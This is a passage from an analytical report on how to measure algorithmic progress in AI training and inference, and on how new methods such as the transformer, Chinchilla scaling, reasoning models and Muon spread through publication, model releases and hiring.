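The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and expected data to explain most of the progress. He argued that forecasters were wrong to label everything except compute as "algorithmic". In his experience, few new algorithms had made a large difference. The exceptions were reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and better ways of arranging the later stages of pre-training, both of which depend heavily on data.

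Millidge's main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. Their architectures are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to a larger dataset that its developers aimed at the skills people test. As evidence of spending on data, he notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from the big AI companies as far as he could tell.

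This evidence is weaker than the experiment. The Qwen3 comparison is good evidence that architecture did not cause the improvement, but it doesn't hold compute constant, because a larger dataset takes more compute to train on. The spending shows that companies expect data to be worth the money, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge himself said he was offering no detailed evidence.

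In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge explains how data could have such a large effect. A model learns common patterns before rarer ones. Advanced mathematics is rare in unfiltered web text, so a model needs a lot of capacity and training to learn it after more common material such as celebrity gossip and forum posts. If developers fill the dataset with mathematics instead, a much smaller model can learn it. Millidge still thinks that a lot of progress comes from data, but he now attributes some of it to better architectures, better optimisers and longer training.

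In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge moves further from his original position. He argues that the main purpose of a new architecture is to remove whatever stops models from getting larger, so a comparison at a fixed small size misses most of its value. QK-norm, for example, keeps certain numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing too large. It barely changes the loss of a small model, but large models can become unstable during training without it. Patel and Han make the same point about their own result.

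Compute-equivalent gain is hard to apply to such methods. If training with the old method breaks down before it matches the new method's performance, no amount of compute is enough, so the gain has no finite value.

The choice of metric also affects how much progress is attributed to data. Better data can greatly improve a model's answers to science questions while hardly changing its loss on a fixed collection of web pages. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader noted that the MIT study had explained all but about a factor of three of the 22,000-fold gain without data, which seemed to leave little of the gain for data to explain. A co-author replied that the study measured loss and couldn't settle data's contribution to capabilities in general.

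In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, most of the progress came from more productive tokens and less from more productive parameters, which is consistent with Millidge's view. But Anson Ho calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Even if the result held, it wouldn't settle the question, because a better learning algorithm can also make each token more productive.

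### GPT-2 for $73

Steven Byrnes also separates out the contributions of hardware and engineering. He compares GPT-2 with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program for training a small chatbot. Karpathy estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less, which means the cost halved every nine months on average.

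Byrnes suggested one way to divide the 600.

| Cause | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Epoch AI's trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | Guess, partly from published ablations |
| Engineering | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | Guess |
| Total | 600× | Karpathy's two cost figures |

Only the total comes from the two training runs. The hardware factor is an industry trend over seven years (1.3⁷ ≈ 6), and it may not match the chips used. The other three factors multiply to 100, which is the total divided by the hardware factor, but other splits, such as 10, 2.5 and 4, would give the same product. Byrnes offered his split as a check that his general account was plausible.

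Karpathy's figures do support a simpler division, between the price of a chip-hour and the number of chip-hours used. GPT-2 took 32 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours, at $8 each. Nanochat took eight chips for three hours, or 24 chip-hours, at about $3 each. The price of a chip-hour fell 2.6-fold and the number of chip-hours fell 224-fold. Calculating how much of the 224-fold drop came from faster chips and how much from less computation would require each chip's peak speed and the share of it that each run used.

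Patel and Han's experiment provides an independent check on Byrnes's estimates, because it also starts from GPT-2's recipe and pages linked from Reddit. Its separate gains of 3.7 for recipes and 12.0 for data are close to his 5 and 8. Its combined gain of 15 fits his estimates less well, because dividing the remaining factor of 100 by 15 would leave nearly 7 for engineering and for anything in nanochat that the OLMo-2 recipe lacks.

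Engineering alone probably can't explain that gap. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published figures for the share of peak speed that training runs achieved: 30% for an Nvidia run on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Another commenter noted that GPT-2 ran on Google's TPU chips, which are known for high utilisation. Even Byrnes's 2.5 may therefore be too high. Nanochat's newer techniques, such as the Muon optimiser, could explain some of the rest.

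Anyone with a few hundred dollars could measure the data factor much better by training nanochat on OpenWebText and finding out how much more it costs to match GPT-2.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that architecture appears to have contributed the most to the records in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the dataset is fixed. Claude sorted the improvements into categories, so the breakdown reflects its judgement rather than an ablation.

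### The teacher's missing compute

Some of the apparent gain from better data arises only because most compute figures leave out the compute used for the teacher model that produced distilled or synthetic training data.

Let S be the student's training compute, T the teacher's, and C′ the compute that would be needed to reach the student's ability without a teacher. The usual calculation gives a gain of C′/S. If n students share the cost of one teacher, the gain is

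C′/(S + T/n).

Suppose that S is 10²⁴ FLOP, T is 10²⁵ and C′ is 5 × 10²⁴. The usual calculation gives a gain of 5. If the teacher has only one student, the true gain is 0.45, because distillation more than doubled the total compute. With ten students, the true gain is 2.5. None of these figures include the compute the teacher uses to generate text.

A company that has already paid for the teacher can reasonably use the first figure. The figure is misleading if taken as the cost of reaching that ability from nothing.

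In practice, these sources of progress can be hard to separate. Anson Ho and Arden Berg note in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) that DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from an earlier version of its reasoning model R1, which was built on the older V2.5. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for the released R1. The $6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the training of that model and leaves out much of the work behind it.

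Missing teacher compute can't explain all of the measured progress, though. Anson Ho points out that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast rates of progress.

### The falling price of inference

Distillation also makes models cheaper to run, which training compute doesn't measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the cost of a given level of performance had fallen between April 2024 and late 2025. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token on the market. A model that writes ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price therefore counts as no cheaper. They then fitted

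ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·ln(p/(1 − p)) + β₂t,

where p is the share of questions the model answers correctly and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

Among the models that offered the best combination of price and score, the price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Prices can fall because answers take fewer or cheaper operations, hardware gets cheaper, or profit margins shrink. To reduce the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their prices near cost. The researchers then divided by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to algorithms.

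The remainder includes any other unmeasured factors. Hosting companies may also have cut their margins on open models, and many of the savings may come from better data or larger teacher models. The rate also varies widely with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Software engineering had only 21 data points, which were also consistent with no fall in prices.

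Byrnes thinks that distillation is the main cause of the 3-fold decline. A commenter objected that inventing distillation should cut costs only once, after which small models would improve at the same pace as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher allows a smaller student. For example, a developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach certain benchmark scores by distilling an older Claude model, but only 40 billion by distilling a newer one. The cost of those scores would then keep falling as long as the largest models improve. This is a convincing reply about prices, but it also means that their fall depends partly on ever more expensive training runs.

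Developers can also make inference cheaper by spending more on training. A small model trained for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends can match a larger one and costs less to run. Patel and Han say that leading companies train up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. This makes inference more efficient but training less efficient.

Other savings come from using less memory. To generate each token, a model has to read stored information about all the earlier tokens, which takes longer than the arithmetic when the text is long. Grouped-query attention reduces the amount of stored information. Millidge credits it and related methods with extending the text that models can handle from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. One of Patel and Han's recipes includes grouped-query attention, but their experiment doesn't count savings of this kind.

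Byrnes warns against treating the estimate of 3-fold a year from *The Price of Progress* as confirmation of two others, the 2.7-fold fall in pre-training compute from Ho and colleagues and Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold. *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of answering questions, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to reach a given loss. Amodei's figure refers to a third quantity.

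### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers. Many are around 1.2×, some are around 2×, and very occasionally one is around 10×. An earlier estimate put the overall rate of progress at 1.68× a year. Amodei said that progress had probably sped up since then and that the estimate left out "efficiency and hardware". He guessed that the rate was now about 4× a year.

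Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, found this hard to believe. Seven years at 4-fold a year is about 16,000-fold, and even on a more cautious reading, he thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes's own tally of improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, after the transformer arrived, comes to about 10-fold. He suspects that much of the difference is double counting, where engineers recover speed they lost when they added more chips, or adapt a model to a new chip that handles less precise numbers faster. In the second case, the hardware figures already include the chip's higher peak speed.

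The 3,000 figure is Byrnes's, however, not Amodei's. If progress ran at 1.68-fold a year for four years and 4-fold a year for three, the total would be about 500-fold. Byrnes rejects this reading because three 10× discoveries alone would give 1,000-fold. But Amodei doesn't say how many such discoveries there have been, and experiments show that the combined effect of separate gains is often less than their product.

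Amodei measures his multipliers in dollars, so the 4 probably includes cheaper hardware. Whether anything gets counted twice depends on what the 4 is multiplied by. In the same essay, he uses it to judge the dollar cost of DeepSeek-V3. He would expect a model as good as the leading American ones to cost 3 to 4 times less after about a year. V3 was weaker than those models, which he generously counted as another factor of 2, so a cost about 8 times lower would have been on trend. This calculation counts nothing twice because it compares dollars with dollars.

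Suppose instead that a forecaster multiplies the 4 by the fivefold yearly growth in training FLOP and gets 20-fold. That growth already includes the 30% more FLOP that each dollar buys every year, so the forecaster counts the 30% twice. Spending grew only 5/1.3, or about 3.8-fold, and 3.8 times 4 is about 15. The forecast is too high by a factor of 1.3 after one year and 2.2 after three, and by more if the 4 also includes engineering that only kept the chips busy.

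Byrnes is therefore right that Amodei's estimate isn't a rate of algorithmic progress in FLOP, but his criticism applies better to people who use it that way than to Amodei's own calculation. The estimate is still a guess, and Amodei gives no data to check it against. Nanochat's saving over seven years averages 2.5-fold a year in dollars, including hardware improvements, though only for a very small model.

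### Reasoning models

Amodei's 4-fold rate also leaves out the change that made reasoning models possible, which he treats separately as a "shift in the paradigm". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration in three of its four measures of capability to reasoning models, which needed little extra training compute.

Ho and Berg estimated how much pre-training would have brought the same improvement:

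1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores.
2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Read off the curve how much pre-training compute would produce the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide this by the ordinary model's training compute.

The gain was about 9-fold for o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

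Some of this gain came from extra inference rather than training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and Ho and Berg assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. If so, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without thinking measures the effect of the training, and the further improvement with thinking measures the effect of the extra inference. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be two factors of roughly 3 multiplied together.

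The inference takes a lot of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking increased this another 10 to 20 times, so an answer could take 20 to 60 times as many tokens as before. The philosopher Toby Ord has mainly treated reinforcement learning as a way to make large amounts of inference useful, which takes much more compute every time someone uses the model. Others regard it as a way to train a smarter model with little compute, because reasoning models do better than their base models in mathematics and science even with thinking turned off. The Claude comparison gives some support to both views.

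Ho and Berg list several weaknesses in their estimate. They had few models to fit, some of the test questions may have been in the training data, and they had to guess which models formed a pair. Better pre-training methods may also have raised their comparison curve, which would make the gain from reasoning look too small. A large gain may correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text for it.

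The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, but showed almost no improvement on GeoBench or a creative writing test. Their largest gains tend to be in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

### Why post-training is the hardest part to measure

Published estimates for other post-training methods are rough. Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5-fold to 30-fold for individual techniques. Anthropic's safety policy includes an informal estimate of 3-fold a year for post-training as a whole, but Anson Ho notes that it gives no reasoning for this figure. Calculating a rate from the individual gains would require knowing how often new techniques appear and how well they combine.

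One of the few available figures for post-training compute is an outside estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. It also says that o1, which had similar scores, may have used a quite different amount.

Millidge observes that reinforcement learning still has no widely accepted public equivalent of the Chinchilla scaling law, so even with better figures, outsiders couldn't easily tell a better method from heavier spending on the old one. This problem was especially serious early on. When Amodei wrote in January 2025, spending on reinforcement learning was so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and a rate of progress measured then would have mixed the discovery of the method with its first rapid expansion.

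Methods and data are also harder to separate in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. The data for reinforcement learning consists largely of tasks, simulated software environments and programs that check the results. Neither this data nor the method that learns from it is much use without the other. Patel and Han could use GPT-2's recipe to train a model on a dataset from 2025, but there is no 2019 version of reasoning training to pair with modern tasks.

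Small experiments are a poor substitute for tests on capable models. Anson Ho thinks it plausible that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. A useful test would need to start with a capable model, apply old and new post-training methods to it with equal compute and the same tasks, and count the inference compute each method uses to produce its answers. The leading companies could run this comparison on their own models and publish only the ratio between the two results, without revealing the methods.

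## How papers and model releases have made new methods known

Outsiders know about most of the methods described so far because someone chose to publish them. Four dates matter for each method: when researchers had the idea, when they first disclosed it, when it was first used in a leading model (as far as is known), and when an independent group got it to work. The first date matters most for estimating progress at the frontier, and the last for estimating how fast others catch up, but analysts often have only the date of disclosure.

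### The transformer and Chinchilla

Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. A 2014 paper on translation had already introduced attention, which lets a network use any part of a text directly, but had combined it with a network that read one word at a time. The Google team dropped that network and kept the attention. Their paper described the architecture and training settings in full, and Google released code within days. In June 2018 OpenAI used the architecture for its first GPT model, which showed that another lab could make the method work in a different kind of system from Google's translator.

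DeepMind disclosed Chinchilla scaling in March 2022. The paper covered more than 400 small training runs and a finished model with 70 billion parameters, so DeepMind had probably known the main result since 2021. Rivals could use it without new code by dividing their compute differently between model size and training text, which reduced the compute needed for large models several-fold. Meta took the result into account in its first Llama model, in February 2023, but deliberately used more text than the rule recommends so that the model would be cheaper to run.

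In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that one of the paper's three methods of estimation had given wrong results. Their corrected version agreed with the other two, so the rule still held, but developers had already relied on it for two years before this check.

### A report without the method

OpenAI published a technical report of about 100 pages on GPT-4 in March 2023. The company left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. It described the model only in outline, as a transformer trained to predict text and then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

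Rivals could still learn from the GPT-4 report. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This gave rivals evidence that they could predict the loss of a much larger training run before paying for it, and GPT-4's exam scores showed what abilities such a run might produce.

OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched or beat GPT-4's published scores on most of the usual benchmarks, but nobody outside the two companies can say how similar their methods were.

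### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, again without publishing the training recipe. The announcement showed that such a model was possible, and knowing that is worth money to a competitor. Suppose a proper attempt at a new kind of training costs $20 million and success would be worth $100 million. A company that gives the idea a 10% chance of working expects to get back $10 million, so it doesn't try. If a rival's release raises its estimate to 50%, the expected return is $50 million and the attempt is clearly worthwhile.

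The release also narrowed the range of methods that rivals had to consider. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and published charts in which accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. The charts had no figures on their compute axes, and OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But the announcement included several complete examples of the reasoning, and customers could see how many hidden tokens each answer used because OpenAI charged for them. The price per token was several times that of GPT-4o. Price is only a rough guide to cost, but combined with the token counts it gave rivals an idea of how much inference the method needed.

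DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 and published the R1 paper in January 2025. The simplest version in the paper, R1-Zero, works as follows:

1. Start from a pre-trained model, in this case DeepSeek-V3.
2. Have it write a group of answers to each mathematics or programming problem.
3. Let a program check each answer and give it a reward.
4. Compare each reward r with the others in the group by calculating (r − mean)/standard deviation.
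5. Adjust the model to make answers with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely, and repeat.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Comparing answers within the group replaces the second network that earlier methods needed to estimate how good an answer was. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also described two failed approaches, which may have saved other groups a lot of time.

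Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect with a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, for about $30. That confirmed the mechanism but not the performance of the full R1, whose training data DeepSeek did not release.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. The release of o1 does not fully explain this. DeepSeek had already published the group comparison in February 2024, seven months before o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, described a similar recipe for its Kimi k1.5 in the same week as the R1 paper, too soon to have copied it. Several groups were evidently already working in this direction, and they learned from o1 that it was worth pursuing at full scale.

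### Muon, from a speed contest to Kimi

The Muon optimiser spread in the opposite direction, from the public to the companies. Keller Jordan posted its definition online in October 2024. That month, replacing AdamW, the standard optimiser, with Muon made the record run in the NanoGPT speedrun 35% faster.

An optimiser turns the errors from each training step into a matrix of changes for each weight matrix. A few directions usually dominate these changes, so the network may learn slowly from rarer patterns. Any such matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S their sizes. Muon replaces it with approximately

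UVᵀ,

which gives every direction the same size. An exact decomposition would take too long, so Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications that gets close enough. In Jordan's *Muon optimizer*, the code repository, the advertised benefit is over 30% better use of training data for less than 3% more running time.

The mathematical idea behind Muon had been published about nine years earlier, but publication alone had not made it useful. David Carlson and colleagues used a version of it in 2015, and Jordan added their work to the Muon write-up only in July 2025. Another group tried something similar in 2022 and found that well-tuned standard training did better, which may be why hardly anyone noticed the idea.

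Jordan argues that a contest is better evidence than a paper. Optimiser papers often compare the new method with a badly tuned AdamW, and the field has largely ignored the many optimisers reported to beat it. In the speedrun, anyone who could make AdamW work as well as Muon would set a record by switching back, since each step of AdamW is faster. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, and all kept Muon. This is a good argument about small models, but Jordan left open whether Muon would work beyond 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

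In February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that the Muon optimizer's advantage shrank in larger models because some weights grew too large. They fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They also found that the typical size of an update depended on the shape of the matrix, and rescaled the updates to remove the difference. With both changes, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW did, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. They used the modified Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

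*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, describes a further problem. In a medium-sized test, some attention scores passed 1,000, which can make training collapse. Moonshot's researchers began scaling down the responsible weights whenever a score passed 100, and the full run, on 15.5 trillion tokens, then finished without any sudden jumps in the loss. The model has 32 billion parameters active for each token, so the run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula 6ND.

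Other groups confirmed the gain but not its size. Essential AI found in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that Muon gave a better trade-off between compute and training time than AdamW. Weights & Biases' *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that Muon and similar optimisers were 30% to 40% faster per step than a carefully tuned AdamW. The later paper from the same project put the advantage at 1.4-fold in its smallest models and only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon still matched or beat AdamW in models with up to 72 billion parameters and about 5 × 10²² FLOP of training, and that it gained more from larger batches. Moonshot's 1.9 is therefore best treated as a self-reported figure for its own set-up.

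That set-up also happened to suit Muon. *Dion3* (2026) points out that the training software of the time stored data in a way that worked well with Muon, which newer versions no longer do. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small matrices, so Muon's extra calculations take little compute. A company with a different architecture could still need months of engineering after reading every Moonshot paper.

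By 2026 Muon was a standard tool. PyTorch, the most widely used software library for training neural networks, offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's. The developers of GLM 4.5, another Chinese model, also adopted it, according to varunneal, a contestant in the speedrun. DeepSeek lists it among the main changes in its V4 model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use it.

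### The dates side by side

| Method | Idea | First disclosure | First known frontier use | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention in 2014, attention alone by early 2017 | June 2017 | June 2017, Google's translation model | June 2018, OpenAI's first GPT |
| Chinchilla scaling | Probably 2021 | March 2022 | March 2022, Chinchilla | 2024, re-analysis and new experiments |
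| GPT-4's training methods | Before August 2022 | Outline only, March 2023 | Training finished August 2022 | Scores matched by March 2024, methods unknown |
| Reasoning models | Unknown, before September 2024 | Result in September 2024, recipe in January 2025 | September 2024, o1 | January 2025, small scale |
| Muon | 2015 in an early form, 2024 as Muon | October 2024 | July 2025, Kimi K2 | February 2025, Moonlight |

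The idea column is the least reliable, because companies rarely say when their work began. The frontier column can also be wrong, because it lists the first disclosed use of a method, and a company may have used it in secret before that.

Five famous cases are also a poor sample, because all of them worked and people remember them for that reason. A fairer picture requires starting with a finished model and tracing each method in it to its source.

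### Barnett's catalogue

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of 2024. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, chose these models because their developers had described the training in detail. From the reports on both models and three of their predecessors, he listed 36 innovations that the developers had used, then followed the citations back to the original papers. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper, including ablations, and noted the speed of the hardware. When a paper lacked figures, he sometimes got them from its authors.

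The amount of compute varies enormously between entries. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The entry that used the most, a 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 entries needed almost no FLOP, mostly because their methods perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of those nine still required thousands of chips to test.

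Among the other 27, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew much more slowly, so researchers were also spending more. Even so, a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the catalogue, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, though he expects them to matter more if experiments keep growing.

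The figures leave out failed experiments, earlier research and most later tests at a larger scale, so they are a poor guide to how much compute it took to find and prove the innovations. Muon shows how much the later tests can matter. Jordan developed it on small models, and under Barnett's rules it would count as needing little compute. Training Moonlight, the first large test, took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,500 times as much as the whole transformer paper. A group limited to GPT-2's compute could have invented Muon but would not have known whether to trust it in a large model.

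Barnett also notes the opposite error. Researchers would probably use compute more carefully if they had less of it, so they probably needed less than they spent.

The catalogue also excludes post-training and everything that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use but have not published. Developers tend to cite their own work, which skews the list further. For example, 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Industry produced 29 of the 36 papers, so a catalogue like this depends on companies continuing to publish.

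### The narrowing of publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article, which says that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

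According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that researchers learned earlier under the new process what they could publish, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a company can publish that many papers and still withhold the few that matter most to its competitors.

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, delaying publication by six months gives a lab a lead equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute. That lead is useful but not decisive. Papers that are never published would make a much larger difference, but outsiders can't count them.

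Companies have also published less about their finished models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, so Barnett could not have repeated his study on the successor to Llama 3.

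Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, that scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The fall in the index's average score is weaker evidence that companies withhold such information, because the 2025 edition changed the questions and raised the standard, and many questions concern other matters, such as how people use the models.

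In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, but remained higher than in 2014. Industry papers were less well documented than academic ones until 2018, but have been better documented since.

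Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, so they lose little by documenting it well. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the published literature has become easier to check but less representative of what companies know.

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a leading developer that still published at length in 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) describes a 58-page technical report with nearly 300 authors. DeepSeek had published one of V4's architectural changes on the last day of 2025, about four months before the model appeared. However, V4 did not include a new kind of memory that DeepSeek had published in January 2026, so a company's papers do not always show what its next model will contain.

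Detailed reports let outsiders calculate savings for themselves. Kimi K2, for example, compares mixture-of-experts models in which each token used 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 48 of the sub-networks. The 1-in-48 model reached the same loss with 1.69 times less compute than the 1-in-8 model and 1.15 times less than the 1-in-32 model. Moonshot also published its reason for not doubling the number of attention heads, the parts of the network that compare tokens. Doubling them lowered the loss by about 1% at most, but would have made inference on long texts take 83% more compute.

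Even these developers say much less about data. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page puts the training set at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists DeepSeek's data collection and labelling methods as undisclosed. DeepSeek and Alibaba both let anyone download their models, but they scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 on the transparency index.

### What estimates from papers leave out

An estimate built on papers can count only published methods, and companies have the strongest reason to withhold the methods that help them most. Suppose a company finds eight improvements of 1.2× each and two of 2× each, and their gains multiply to about 17×. If it publishes only the eight small ones, outsiders can account for about 4.3×, or roughly half the total on a logarithmic scale. They would also conclude that progress comes from many small steps.

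Methods for preparing data are easier to hide than changes to architecture. Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture, but the weights don't show how the developer filtered the training text. Barnett's catalogue lists eight architectural changes and nine ways of spreading training over many chips, but only four methods for data, two of which concern tokenizers. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain. A count of methods doesn't measure their value, but the contrast suggests that catalogues of papers miss much of the work on data.

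A growing delay between discovery and disclosure makes progress seem slower than it is, whereas a constant delay shifts only the dates. If the delay rises steadily from zero to six months over two years of research, those 24 months of discoveries take 30 months to appear, and the apparent rate of progress is 20% too low.

Published gains can also be too high, because researchers seldom publish failures and sometimes make the badly tuned comparisons that Jordan criticises. Barnett largely avoided this problem by counting only methods that developers had used in a large model. The MIT researchers did so by remeasuring most of the gains in their ablations, but they too could test only public methods.

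Estimates based on the compute and scores of released models include gains from secret methods, since a method can improve a model whether or not anyone has described it. Subtracting the gains from known methods doesn't isolate those from secret ones, because the remainder also reflects better data, distillation and errors in the compute figures. The MIT experiment left a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and the published record doesn't show how much of it came from secret methods.

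## Hiring, leaks and imitation as routes by which methods spread

A method that a company never publishes can still reach its rivals. Researchers change jobs, employees talk to reporters, and competitors study a released model or train on its answers. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did, copy it and catch up.

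### What a researcher takes to a new job

According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI research depends on skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running enormous computing clusters. These skills are *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but can't easily write down. A company can acquire it quickly by hiring someone who has it.

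Researchers also remember what failed. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to fix a problem, only one works, and each costs $5 million to test. A company that tests them in random order will spend $27.5 million on average to find the one that works. If a new employee knows that six fail, the average drops to $12.5 million, even if the employee never learned which one works. Knowing which projects a former employer gave the most people and chips also helps narrow the search.

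All eight Google researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left the company by 2023. Their experience was valuable to rivals even though Google had published the architecture. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI and later worked on its reasoning models. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar founded Essential AI, whose researchers later tested Muon. Noam Shazeer, who had also done early work on mixture of experts, co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring him back.

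Meta tried to catch up by hiring on a large scale. In mid-2025, after Llama 4 was poorly received, it set up a new lab and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including several who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 155.1 on the ECI, against 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from the month before, so Meta had nearly caught up within about nine months. Hiring was only part of the reason, since Meta also spent heavily on chips and paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

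Hiring helps leading companies as well as those that are behind. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that researchers move in both directions between companies with more compute and companies with less. The richest companies can also pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

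### What an employer can prevent

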